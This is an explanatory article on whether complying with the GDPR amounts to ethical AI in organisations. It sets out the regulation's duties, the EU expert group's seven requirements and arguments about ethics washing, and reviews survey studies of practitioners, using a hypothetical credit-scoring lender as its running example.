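# GDPR compliance as AI ethics in organisations: where data-protection law and ethical principles overlap and diverge

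## What the GDPR requires and what AI ethics asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on how organisations may handle information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with building and using artificial intelligence. The term also covers the many sets of principles that companies, governments and professional bodies have published. Both the law and the principles apply to many of the AI systems firms use, because these systems learn from data about people or produce scores and decisions about them. Many organisations treat complying with the GDPR as enough to make their AI ethical, provided they obtain consent, explain the system to clients and process data lawfully. Whether they are right depends first on what the law and the principles contain.

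### Who is who under the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) governs the processing of personal data. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. A name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier is enough to make someone identifiable, and so are a few facts about their health, finances or social background that together point to them. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with such data, including collecting, storing, combining, disclosing and deleting them.

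The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for that processing. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a hosting company does for its customers. The GDPR also covers firms outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It does not cover purely personal or household activities, or the work of police and prosecutors, to which other laws apply.

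In a hypothetical case, a lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software vendor, which trained it on the records of past borrowers. The lender enters each applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the model returns a score estimating how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender uses that score in deciding whether to lend. The applicants are the data subjects. The lender is the controller because it chose to score them and chose the means. The lender is also the vendor's client, so a promise by the vendor to explain its product to clients does not by itself extend to the applicants.

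The vendor's legal position depends on how it delivers the model. If it scores applicants on its own servers, following the lender's instructions, it is a processor. If it hands over the software and never sees an application, it is neither controller nor processor for the scoring, although it was the controller of the borrowers' records if it decided to train on them. The scoring is profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including their economic situation or reliability.

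### Principles, lawful bases and rights

Article 5 sets out the principles that all processing of personal data must satisfy. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent to the data subject. Under purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not use it in ways incompatible with them. A lender, for example, would struggle to justify using loan applications to market holidays. Data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. Accuracy requires the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and storage limitation requires it to keep data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Integrity and confidentiality require security against loss, damage and unauthorised access. Accountability makes the controller responsible for complying with all the other principles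 and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. Much of the paperwork associated with the GDPR comes from this requirement to demonstrate compliance.

For processing to be lawful, at least one of the six grounds in Article 6, known as lawful bases, must apply:

- the data subject has consented to the processing for one or more specific purposes;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with the data subject, or for steps that the data subject requests before entering one;
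- the controller has a legal obligation that makes the processing necessary;
- the processing is necessary to protect someone's vital interests;
- the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority;
- the processing is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, and the interests or fundamental rights of the data subject do not override them.

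Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and it is valid only if it meets the regulation's conditions. The lender might never ask for consent, because it can argue that it needs to assess an applicant before agreeing to the loan they requested. Article 9 forbids processing special category data unless one of its listed exceptions applies, the first of which is explicit consent. Special category data include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation.

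Data subjects also have rights against the controller. The right of access entitles an applicant to learn whether the lender is processing data about them, to receive a copy, and to find out the purposes, the recipients and, if the data came from elsewhere, any available information about the source. The right to erasure lets the applicant have data deleted on certain grounds, for instance when the lender no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. It does not apply where the lender must keep the data to meet a legal obligation or to defend a legal claim.

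The right to object applies mainly to direct marketing and to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests. An objection to direct marketing always ends the processing. In the other two cases, the controller must stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. A loan applicant can therefore object if the lender bases its scoring on legitimate interests, but not if it relies on the loan contract. The lender chooses the basis without the applicant's involvement, and that choice determines whether the applicant can object.

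Two further provisions matter for AI. Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

### Enforcement

Each member state has an independent supervisory authority that enforces the regulation. A data subject can complain to it without hiring a lawyer or going to court, and can take the authority to court if it fails to handle the complaint or gives no update on it within three months. Data subjects can also sue a controller directly and claim compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by an infringement. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, issues guidelines and resolves disputes between them through binding decisions.

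The fines have two ceilings. For breaches of the basic principles, the lawful bases, the conditions for consent or the rights of data subjects, an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €10 million or 2% for breaches of more administrative duties, including the duty to carry out a DPIA. For a lender with a turnover of €2 billion, the higher ceiling is €80 million. Authorities set the amount by weighing factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional, and how far the company cooperated.

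They do use these powers against large firms. On 21 September 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a €403 million fine against Google over its processing of location data, after an inquiry the regulator had opened on its own initiative. According to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026), this was the Irish authority's fourth-largest fine, and three more of its investigations into Google were still open.

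### Where the principles of AI ethics came from

The principles of AI ethics come from academic debate and published guidelines, not legislation. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, trace the academic discussion back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Policymakers and the media took up the subject much later. Stahl and colleagues use two 2016 reports to the US President as a rough marker of the growth in public attention, after which universities, public bodies and industry published many guidelines. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, name some of the publishers: Google and the software company SAP, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International, the engineers' association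 IEEE, and a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC.

The documents resemble one another despite their varied authorship. Stahl and colleagues, citing a 2019 review by Jobin and others, describe a relatively stable set of values that recurs across regions and cultures, including justice, freedom, transparency, trust, dignity and solidarity. They add that the list is long and hard to delimit. Organisations can also share these values and still disagree about how to apply them. Two lenders, for example, can both endorse justice but disagree about whether a credit score should include an applicant's postcode.

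The problems that the values are meant to address extend well beyond data, and Stahl and colleagues sort them into three groups. The first arises from machine learning, the technique by which systems such as the credit-scoring model derive patterns from past examples. Only this group covers data protection, under control over personal data, and it also includes unreliable outputs and the difficulty of seeing how a system arrives at them. The second group concerns life in a digital society and includes lost jobs, the concentration of economic power, access to public services for vulnerable people, the environment, democracy and military uses. The third is metaphysical and includes questions such as whether a machine could become conscious and so acquire a moral status of its own.

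People who work with AI nonetheless rate privacy near the top of ethical principles. Between September 2021 and April 2022, Khan and colleagues surveyed 99 AI practitioners and "lawmakers" (their term, which includes practising lawyers) in twenty countries. Of the respondents, 77.8% endorsed transparency as an important principle, 71.7% accountability and 69.7% privacy. The researchers recruited participants through industry contacts, law forums and social media, and asked them to rate a ready-made list, so the figures are better evidence of what these people recognise as AI ethics than of what their employers do.

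### The seven requirements

The best-known European statement came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission had appointed. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text in April 2019. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises it, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. Obeying the law and respecting ethical principles thus appear as separate conditions from the outset. The guidelines then set seven requirements for AI systems:

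- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and humans keep proper oversight of the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance: the organisation respects privacy and data protection, and also looks after the quality and integrity of its data and controls access to them;
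- transparency: the organisation can trace how the system works, explains its decisions in a manner suited to the person concerned, and tells people when they are dealing with an AI system;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and accessible to people with disabilities, and those with a stake in it take part throughout its life;
- societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and its makers consider the environment and other living beings;
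- accountability: someone is responsible for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

Privacy and data governance is one of the seven requirements, but several of the others also overlap with GDPR articles. In July 2020 the expert group followed the guidelines with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist for organisations to assess themselves. The group had tested an earlier version with volunteers in the second half of 2019, through a survey and interviews.

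### Binding law and voluntary principles

Transparency and accountability are both principles in Article 5 of the GDPR and requirements of the expert group, which makes the two frameworks easy to confuse. The GDPR's duties apply to the processing of personal data, whereas the ethical requirements apply to the AI system and its effects on people. In the GDPR, accountability means that the controller is responsible for complying with the data-protection principles and can demonstrate that it does. The expert group's version extends to the system's outcomes, whatever their cause. A lender could document every step of its data handling and satisfy the legal principle while nobody in the firm took responsibility for the loans that the model wrongly refused.

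The consequences of a breach also differ. If the lender ignores an access request, the applicant can complain to the supervisory authority, which can order the lender to comply and fine it. If the lender has publicly adopted the seven requirements and then neglects societal well-being, no authority can punish it unless the same conduct also breaks a law. The European Commission describes the assessment list as a tool for developers and deployers "who want to implement the key requirements in practice". In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 69.7% of respondents named the absence of legal frameworks as an obstacle to AI ethics, and 68.7% named the lack of monitoring bodies. The survey closed before the EU adopted its AI Act, which has since made some of these ethical demands legally binding. Professional codes may have little influence even on the people they address. Khan and colleagues cite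 a study by McNamara and others that found no evidence that the ACM's code of ethics influenced decisions in software engineering.

The GDPR is full of open terms, such as "fairly", "appropriate" measures and "compelling legitimate grounds", so precision does not explain how it differs from ethics. When the lender and an applicant disagree about what such a term demands, an authority and ultimately a court will decide, and the lender has to accept the answer. A firm that adopts an ethical principle, by contrast, usually interprets it itself. Legal duties therefore carry more weight in practice, and a manager with a limited budget has a good reason to attend to them first.

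Law also changes through negotiation, as the GDPR may now. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily count. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states' governments rejected it in their common position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). As White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks between the EU institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. If the narrower definition had become law, some of the lender's duties might have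 lapsed, even though the applicants, the model and the consequences of a wrong score would have stayed the same.

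## Three claims about how compliance relates to ethics

A manager who answers an ethical question about an AI system with "we comply with the GDPR" could mean several things. The strongest is the identity claim, that any firm complying with the GDPR has met its ethical obligations regarding AI. A single firm that complies and still wrongs people with its AI would refute this claim.

According to the floor claim, compliance is the ethical minimum, and firms have obligations beyond it. This is incompatible with the identity claim, under which firms have no further obligations. The floor claim would fail as a general rule if a firm could break the GDPR without doing anything wrong, or if obeying the law meant wronging someone.

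The proxy claim is that compliance is evidence that a firm behaves ethically in other respects too. This depends on whether ethical firms are more likely to comply than other firms, so a single unethical firm that complies does not refute it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all lenders treat borrowers well, and that 95% of those lenders have their GDPR documents in order, compared with 90% of the others. If a lender's documents are in order, the probability that it treats borrowers well rises from 50% to about 51%. If they are not, it falls to about 33%. On these figures, an outsider learns much more from non-compliance than from compliance.

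Outsiders often cannot confirm even that an organisation complies with the GDPR. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of industry views, found that organisations rely on third parties' compliance claims, which are often unverified. A lender that knows only that its vendor calls a credit-scoring model GDPR-compliant knows little about how the vendor handles data, and even less about the vendor's ethics.

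### The argument that compliance is enough

Some privacy specialists held a view close to the identity claim when the GDPR took effect. In *Choose Humanity*, a speech to an international conference of privacy regulators, Giovanni Buttarelli (2018), then the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), described "very distinguished privacy experts" who wanted to stay out of ethics and philosophy. They thought that rules on lawfulness, consent and legitimate interests, together with the principle of accountability, were enough. Buttarelli was "not so sure". Some of these experts may have meant only that regulators should keep to the law, which leaves open what firms owe. But in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, the philosopher Floridi (2018) also reports that policymakers in politics and business wonder why they need ethical evaluation when they already have legal compliance.

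The best argument on their side runs as follows:

1. The GDPR puts into law the values that AI ethics names.
2. Its duties are specific and authorities enforce them, whereas ethical principles are vague and voluntary.
3. A firm that meets the duties has therefore done what the values require.

If the argument is sound, the lender's manager can answer the ethical question by checking a list of legal duties, without settling any philosophical dispute.

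### How much of AI ethics the GDPR covers

The GDPR clearly applies to AI systems that process personal data. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) lists the rules on automated decisions, transparency, purpose limitation, data minimisation and privacy by design among the duties that apply to these systems. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Nemitz (2018) calls the regulation the first piece of legislation for AI. He is a European Commission official who led the work to introduce the GDPR, but he wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

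The table sets the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group beside the closest GDPR articles.

| Requirement | Closest GDPR provisions | Coverage | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 22 (significant decisions based solely on automated processing) | Partly covered | Oversight of systems that only advise a human, or whose decisions have minor effects |
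| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 5 and 32 (accuracy and security of personal data) | Partly covered | Whether the model predicts well, and what happens when it fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Articles 5, 6, 9, 25 and 32 | Covered | Only the quality of data that are not personal |
| Transparency | Articles 12 to 15 (information for data subjects, including the logic of certain automated decisions) | Partly covered | A general duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
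| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 5 and 9 (fair processing, special category data) | Partly covered | Any stated test of group fairness, and access for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Not covered | Effects on the environment, future generations and society at large |
| Accountability | Articles 5, 24, 77 to 79 and 82 (responsibility for processing, complaints, compensation) | Partly covered | Responsibility for bad outcomes that involve no breach of data-protection law |

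A generous reading of the articles could upgrade a row or two. Article 35, for instance, requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects on a planned system "where appropriate", which provides some of the participation that the fairness requirement includes. The row on societal and environmental well-being is harder to upgrade. Buttarelli observed that the GDPR concerns the rights of individuals and offers fewer answers the more data processing affects collective interests. Nemitz firmly defends the regulation, but to fill gaps he found in it, he proposed a new legal right to an explanation of AI that processes no personal data, and impact assessments that would cover democracy and all fundamental rights.

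Buttarelli went further, saying that the EU's legislators "did not think about ethics" when they drafted the GDPR, which mentions ethical considerations only three times, in connection with specific professions such as research. The number of mentions is weak evidence, because a law can protect dignity or autonomy without using the word "ethics". Floridi's more plausible account is that ethical views helped shape the text during the negotiations, alongside political and economic ones. That is enough to explain why the GDPR overlaps so much with AI ethics, but it is no reason to expect a complete overlap.

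A defender could respond by appealing to other laws as well. Nemitz was optimistic that EU rules on discrimination and consumer protection would work for AI, and they fill some of the gaps. But the claim then becomes that complying with all applicable law is enough, and a firm's GDPR records alone cannot show that it complies with the other laws.

### Open terms and uneven enforcement

The GDPR's open terms are a problem for the claim that its duties are specific. Its 99 articles come with 173 recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for the articles but are not legally binding. According to Floridi, the articles leave grey areas even on topics they address. He says courts and the European Data Protection Board use the recitals to interpret the articles, but the recitals also need interpreting. He thinks ethics is one of the factors that contribute to that interpretation.

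Suppose the vendor offers the lender a new version of the model that also uses the time of night when people fill in their applications, and that predicts defaults very slightly better. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, but its text does not settle whether a tiny gain in accuracy makes the extra data necessary. The lender has to weigh the gain against the intrusion long before any authority looks at the question. According to the argument for the identity claim, the manager would not have to make this kind of judgement.

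Nemitz defends the GDPR's open wording. Its negotiators faced nearly 4,000 requests for amendments, and he considers compromise texts a proper product of democracy. Open terms also let judges apply an old law to new technology. His example is a tool from Facebook's researchers that analyses some 5,000 points on a moving human body. If such tools can identify people from behind by their shape and movement, data on body shape become personal data without any change to the law. This is a good defence of the GDPR, but it implies that a firm cannot determine its duties just by reading the text.

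Regulators do enforce the GDPR, as the Irish authority's September 2026 fine against Google over location data showed, but nothing guarantees that they enforce it evenly. National authorities decide how to use limited staff, and a fine against one of the world's largest companies is little indication of how likely they are to examine a mid-sized lender. An applicant has to suspect a breach before complaining about it. The EDPS's *Towards a new digital ethics* (2015), published while legislators were still negotiating the GDPR, warned that responsibility becomes hard to establish or enforce once companies trade data across borders. Nemitz lists enforceability among the main advantages of law over ethics, provided that the threat of sanctions is credible and the enforcement proper.

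Strong enforcement weakens the proxy claim, because the more firms comply out of fear of a fine, the less their compliance reveals about how they behave where no fine is possible. The EDPS raised a related question in a blog post about its ethics advisers, asking whether compliance protects the people the law is designed to protect or mainly reduces the organisation's risks.

The argument is also unfair to ethics. Ethical commitments can be fairly exact. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, proposes six minimum criteria for taking a firm's ethical framework seriously:

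- the firm involves outside stakeholders early and regularly;
- someone independent oversees it;
- it makes its decisions and the reasons for them transparent;
- it keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them over others;
- it does not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights;
- it explains how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

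An outsider could check most of these. The word "voluntary" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either "not enforced" or "not obligatory". A promise to a friend creates an obligation even though no authority will fine someone for breaking it. Similarly, the lack of enforcement of an ethical principle shows only that a firm can ignore it with few consequences, not that the firm has no obligation to follow it.

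### Why the conclusion does not follow

Even if the GDPR contained an exact duty for each of the seven requirements, and an authority punished every breach, the identity claim would not follow. A legal duty covers only some of the conduct that a value calls for, so a firm that performs the duty has done only that part.

A hypothetical rule requires a lender to send every refused applicant a plain-language notice within a month, stating that a credit score contributed to the decision. The lender sends the notices on time, but its call-centre records then show that many recipients believe the score is permanent and have stopped applying for credit anywhere. One more sentence in the notice would correct the mistake. Although the lender has fully complied with the rule, transparency requires it to do more once it knows about the misunderstanding.

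Legislators have good reasons to leave such gaps. They write one rule for thousands of different organisations, they have to compromise, and policing every small wrong would not be worth the effort. The online handbook *Trustworthy AI* reproduces further reasons from the expert group: laws can lag behind technology, conflict with ethical norms, or be badly suited to a problem.

Floridi compares the law to the rules of a game, which determine the legal moves but not the good ones. A chess player can follow every rule and still lose. The comparison explains why a firm can do better than comply, but someone who holds the identity claim can accept this and reply that going beyond the law is admirable but not ethically required. To refute them, a critic needs an example of a firm that complies with the law but fails to meet an ethical obligation.

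They can also argue that a democratic legislature has the right to decide what firms owe to the people whose data they use, and that a company oversteps when it adds its own moral views. Nemitz provides much of the material for this argument. He appeals to the principle that a parliament must legislate on any matter essential to fundamental rights or to the state, and he points out that no electorate has approved a company's ethics code. But he concludes that ethics must not replace law, and he expressly welcomes company ethics that go beyond legal requirements. Democratic authority explains why the lender may not use its own moral views as an excuse for doing less than the GDPR requires, but it does not show that the lender can never owe an applicant more.

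### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

The preference for law over ethics is partly a response to ethics washing. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, describes ethics washing as appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a British stamp of product quality). Wagner gives the example of a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. She avoided any responsibility for a data-protection scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people was shared without a legal basis, and blamed the British government for it. The firm used ethics to draw attention away from a legal failure. The GDPR's requirement for a lawful basis would have been far more useful to the patients than the ethics team.

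Wagner argues more broadly that ethics has become the new industry self-regulation. He extends this criticism to the European Commission, which in 2018 planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People can already claim those rights in law, but he argues that restating them as voluntary guidance turns them into "potential fundamental rights" that nobody can enforce in court. Nemitz adds that technology companies have delayed the debate about legislation by financing ethics initiatives.

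These are strong reasons to want binding law, and Wagner counts the GDPR as close to the serious kind of framework his criteria describe, but they don't support the identity claim. Wagner and Nemitz object to firms that use ethics to avoid legal duties. A firm that relies on the identity claim avoids ethical questions by pointing to its legal compliance, and it can use "GDPR-compliant" as a seal of approval as easily as "ethical AI".

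The criticism of ethics washing can also go too far. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) uses "ethics bashing" to mean treating ethics as nothing more than ethics boards, company codes and the like. Bietti traces this to three misunderstandings: that moral philosophy is a communications strategy for covering up bad behaviour, that it competes with political representation and organising, and that it is ivory-tower theorising about problems that people must solve in practice. For Bietti, ethics is a form of inquiry that can be used to evaluate competing policies, including whether to regulate. The argument for the identity claim depends on the narrower view of ethics as boards and codes, because it rests on the weakness of published principles compared with the GDPR. The lender would still have to ask whether it treats applicants rightly even if nobody had ever published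 a principle.

Green (2021) argues that the real dispute is over what "ethics" includes and who gets to define it. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) found that companies vary considerably in how they use the term.

### Hard and soft ethics

Floridi divides digital ethics into hard and soft ethics according to their relation to law. Hard ethics is moral reasoning that helps to make, shape or challenge the law. It can lead to the conclusion that someone ought to break the law, as when Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics addresses the same moral questions but takes existing law as given and concerns what people ought to do beyond it. Floridi also calls it post-compliance ethics, because its recommendations stay within the law. The lender would be practising hard ethics if it campaigned for a stronger right to contest credit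 scores, and soft ethics if it offered every refused applicant a conversation with a loan officer, although no law requires one.

Soft ethics is a version of the floor claim that holds only where the law is decent. Floridi thinks it would be a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments and companies disregard human rights, and he names China, North Korea and Russia. He considers it suitable for the EU, where legislation normally respects human rights. Even there he calls compliance "necessary but insufficient", and he accepts that hard ethics may still be needed to change particular laws. Because the GDPR can be amended, a firm that treats it as its ethical minimum has to check after each amendment whether it still protects what it protected before.

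Floridi also argues that firms have a commercial reason to go beyond compliance, because ethics helps them find socially acceptable opportunities and avoid costly mistakes. This may persuade a board of directors, but it does not establish an obligation, since some wrongs are profitable. Nemitz asked everyone who promotes ethics to disclose their financial ties, and Floridi discloses in his article's last footnote that it is part of research funded by Google. The funding does not affect whether the distinction between hard and soft ethics is sound, though readers may reasonably examine the commercial argument more closely.

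Buttarelli reached a similar position while working at a regulator. The EDPS's 2015 opinion had already said that "adherence to the law is not enough", and it made human dignity the basis of a new digital ethics. The EDPS then set up an Ethics Advisory Group of outside experts, including Floridi. The group's *Towards a digital ethics* (2018) rejected any checklist that would "exhaust ethical reflection" once an organisation had completed it. It also argued that technically complex data-protection rules can distance regulators and firms from the purpose of the right they are applying.

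According to Buttarelli, the project led some regulators to fear that ethics would be a "Trojan Horse" that weakened laws like the GDPR. Some companies feared extra burdens on top of their legal duties, while others saw a chance to make their responsibilities vaguer. Buttarelli replied that law sets the minimum standard and that ethics comes "before, during and after the law". In his view, ethics informs how laws are drafted and interpreted, fills gaps in them, and provides grounds for challenging unjust ones, such as the laws that once permitted slavery.

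### Two thought experiments

Suppose the lender has every document in order. It has a valid lawful basis, tells applicants that it uses a score to set their loan terms, keeps the data secure and deletes it on time. It has a thorough DPIA on file, and a trained employee reviews each decision. But the model is very good at finding people who will repay any loan and are desperate enough to accept any interest rate, and the lender charges them as much as it can. Some of these borrowers skip meals to keep up the payments. Assume that consumer-credit law in the lender's country allows the rates.

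The lender wrongs these borrowers by exploiting them. A village moneylender who knew everyone's troubles could do the same from memory, so the problem is not the handling of the data. If the lender complies with the GDPR while exploiting them, the identity claim is false.

A defender will object that the lender does not comply, because Article 5 requires fair processing and scoring people in order to exploit them is unfair. An authority might well agree. But if "fairly" covers every way of wronging someone through a score, nobody can tell whether a firm complies until they have decided whether it treats people ethically, so the manager can no longer offer compliance as the answer to the ethical question. If "fairly" means something narrower, the lender complies and remains a counterexample.

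Buttarelli described warehouses where a system tracks and records workers' every movement and machines direct them from shelf to shelf. He counted this among practices that call human dignity into question "even if lawful".

Suppose the lender also runs a small program that sorts customers' emails and forwards each one to the right department. The program makes no decisions about anyone, customers know about it, and the lender protects the emails and deletes them on schedule. Article 30 GDPR requires controllers, except some smaller organisations, to keep a record of their processing activities. The employee responsible forgot to enter this program in the record, so the lender has broken the law even though nobody is worse off.

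The missing entry does not affect the identity claim, which holds that compliance is sufficient and implies nothing about breaches. It does challenge the floor claim, because it looks like a breach that is not morally wrong. One reply is that outsiders need the record to verify that the program is harmless. Another, in the spirit of Nemitz, is that firms have a duty to obey democratically made law, even if they behave well otherwise. Both replies make the omission a failing, though a slight one that the lender can correct in a few minutes. Defenders of the floor claim can keep it if they accept that breaches differ enormously in moral weight. A regulator that ranked firms by number of breaches would place a lender with one missing entry below a lender that exploits its borrowers but keeps a perfect file.

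## Evidence that practitioners equate ethics with data protection

Researchers have asked people who build AI which ethical principles they know, apply or attribute to their employer, and privacy usually comes first or close to it. This ranking fits the claim that practitioners equate ethics with data protection, but it fits equally well with the claim that they see data protection as the minimum ethics requires, since people with either view would choose privacy from a list. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to know whether respondents see any ethical obligations beyond handling data lawfully. They have not asked respondents outright whether a firm that complies with the GDPR has met its ethical obligations.

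### What companies claim to abide by

Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Operationalising AI ethics* that for many practitioners, ethical design simply means complying with data protection. They collected 54 survey responses from people in start-ups, larger companies and public bodies, and interviewed six practitioners in the UK. Of the survey respondents, 91% considered it very important to design AI products ethically. The principles they most often attributed to their companies were privacy and security, at 41% (about 22 people). Autonomy and solidarity came last, at 7% (about four people).

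This conclusion is partly an inference. Respondents saw a list of fifteen principles and ticked those that their company "claim[s] to abide by" when developing AI products. A developer can report that her company claims to respect privacy while believing that it owes people much more. If most of these companies had treated data protection as the whole of ethics, most respondents should have ticked the privacy box, but only 41% did. Some may have left it empty because they regard privacy as a legal matter separate from ethics, which would contradict the claim that practitioners equate ethics with data protection.

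Morley and colleagues also explain why companies put privacy first. Respondents and interviewees found it hard to justify the extra time and money for ethical design when they could show no clear return, whereas companies have to spend money on data protection because the law requires it. A lender's data-science team might therefore get a budget for securing applicants' records but none for finding out what happens to the people it refuses. The firm would then act as though ethics and data protection were the same thing, even if none of its employees believed that.

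Half of the respondents said they would leave their job if they were uncomfortable about the ethics of a product they were developing. This suggests that they think ethics requires more than legal compliance, although a survey answer does not commit them to leaving. Morley and colleagues warn that participants were less clear about the meaning of "AI ethics" than expected, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Floridi, a co-author, had argued three years earlier that compliance is necessary but insufficient. A reader who does not share his view could interpret the figures differently, though that is no reason to distrust them.

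### Studies from the GDPR's first years

Stahl and colleagues started their fieldwork in June 2018, weeks after the GDPR began to apply, and finished in December. They interviewed 42 people for ten case studies, including a Dutch municipality, a German agribusiness, health insurers and a company in Cyprus that monitors employees. Data protection was the most prominent concern, and every technical measure the researchers recorded served it. The organisations encrypted data, removed or replaced names, and hired outsiders to look for weaknesses in their systems. Two case studies involved k-anonymity, a technique that makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. Several interviewees said they did not want personal data at all.

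Hardly any interviewees described privacy as a human right or mentioned other human rights. The exception was an Austrian company that predicts risks in supply chains and saw its AI as a way to protect human rights. The interviewees thought of privacy mostly as a technical problem, perhaps partly because everyone interviewed in three of the cases was a technology expert with no background in ethics.

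These organisations did not hold the identity claim, however. Some had ethics review boards or consulted outside stakeholders, and interviewees raised discrimination, human oversight and unequal power between public bodies and companies. But they tended to see many ethical issues as outside their organisation's expertise or remit. They therefore held a version of the floor claim in which others are responsible for most of what ethics requires beyond compliance. A lender with this attitude would agree that refusing credit across a whole poor district raises an ethical issue, but would consider it the government's responsibility.

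For *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Artificial Intelligence (AI) and UK Organisations*, Addis and Kutar surveyed nine specialists about the organisations they worked with. The survey consisted of interviews of about an hour each, held between March and October 2019 with privacy lawyers, data-protection consultants, technology businesspeople and machine-learning experts. The interviewees believed that few organisations fully complied with the GDPR and that many had done the minimum or had not started. One interviewee suspected that these organisations were waiting for a competitor to suffer a major data breach.

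Addis and Kutar also found that firms often confuse data protection with security. When they do, accountability looks like an easy requirement, because a firm can show where it stores its data and who has access. A manager who makes this mistake and also equates GDPR compliance with ethics moves from "our data are secure" to "we comply with the GDPR", and from there to "we are ethical". Yet even if the lender encrypted its applicants' records, it would still need a lawful basis under the GDPR for scoring the applicants.

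Some of the organisations that the specialists described avoided discussing ethics because they feared it would stop them from getting the benefits of AI, while others asked for guidance on whether what they were doing was ethical. The organisations that asked for guidance had not accepted GDPR compliance as proof that they were acting ethically. The others may not have equated ethics with data protection either, since they could avoid the subject without believing that compliance had settled it.

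*AI Management*, an earlier paper by Addis and Kutar based on six interviews from March and April 2019, gives the proxy claim some support. It reports that organisations with better GDPR compliance were likely to introduce AI more cautiously. However, the evidence is specialists' impressions, and the more compliant organisations were often large or in regulated sectors. Such organisations have more to lose and may be cautious out of self-interest.

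American start-ups are a useful comparison because many can avoid the GDPR. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage companies. Most openly endorsed privacy regulation and the values behind it, such as personal autonomy, and some had adopted privacy-protecting practices before any strict law applied to them. One entrepreneur's company had chosen to operate in the US, where rules were weaker, and not in the EU, but he thought this would work only for a while.

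The entrepreneurs had far less respect for the rules on medical AI than for privacy law. Those who discussed the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process called it unnecessarily onerous, unscientific or biased towards established companies, and some looked for loopholes. They apparently judged each law by values they already held. Someone who thinks that the law settles what a firm owes people would not respect some laws and dismiss others, so the entrepreneurs' support for privacy law fits the identity claim poorly. It is compatible with the floor claim, at least where they agree with the law.

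In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Camacho Ibáñez and Villas Olmeda (2022) used 22 interviews and two focus groups to study how Spanish companies put ethical principles into practice. Privacy was one of the main topics, along with ethical principles, explainability and fairness, and interviewees also raised accountability and governance. The researchers recommend regulation for particular sectors, and also that companies write their own codes of ethics and train their staff. This is a version of the floor claim, but it is the researchers' view, and the study does not show how many of the companies shared it.

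### Newer surveys and interviews

All of this fieldwork predates the AI Act and, judging by the publication dates, the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The largest test of whether the pattern has lasted is *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), which surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. About three quarters of the respondents had experience of developing AI. Of these, 92.3% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and the right to privacy, followed by transparency and explainability (89.3%) and accountability (88.0%). The least familiar principle was democracy and the rule of law, at 75.7%. Privacy was also the principle they most often considered in their work, with transparency second.

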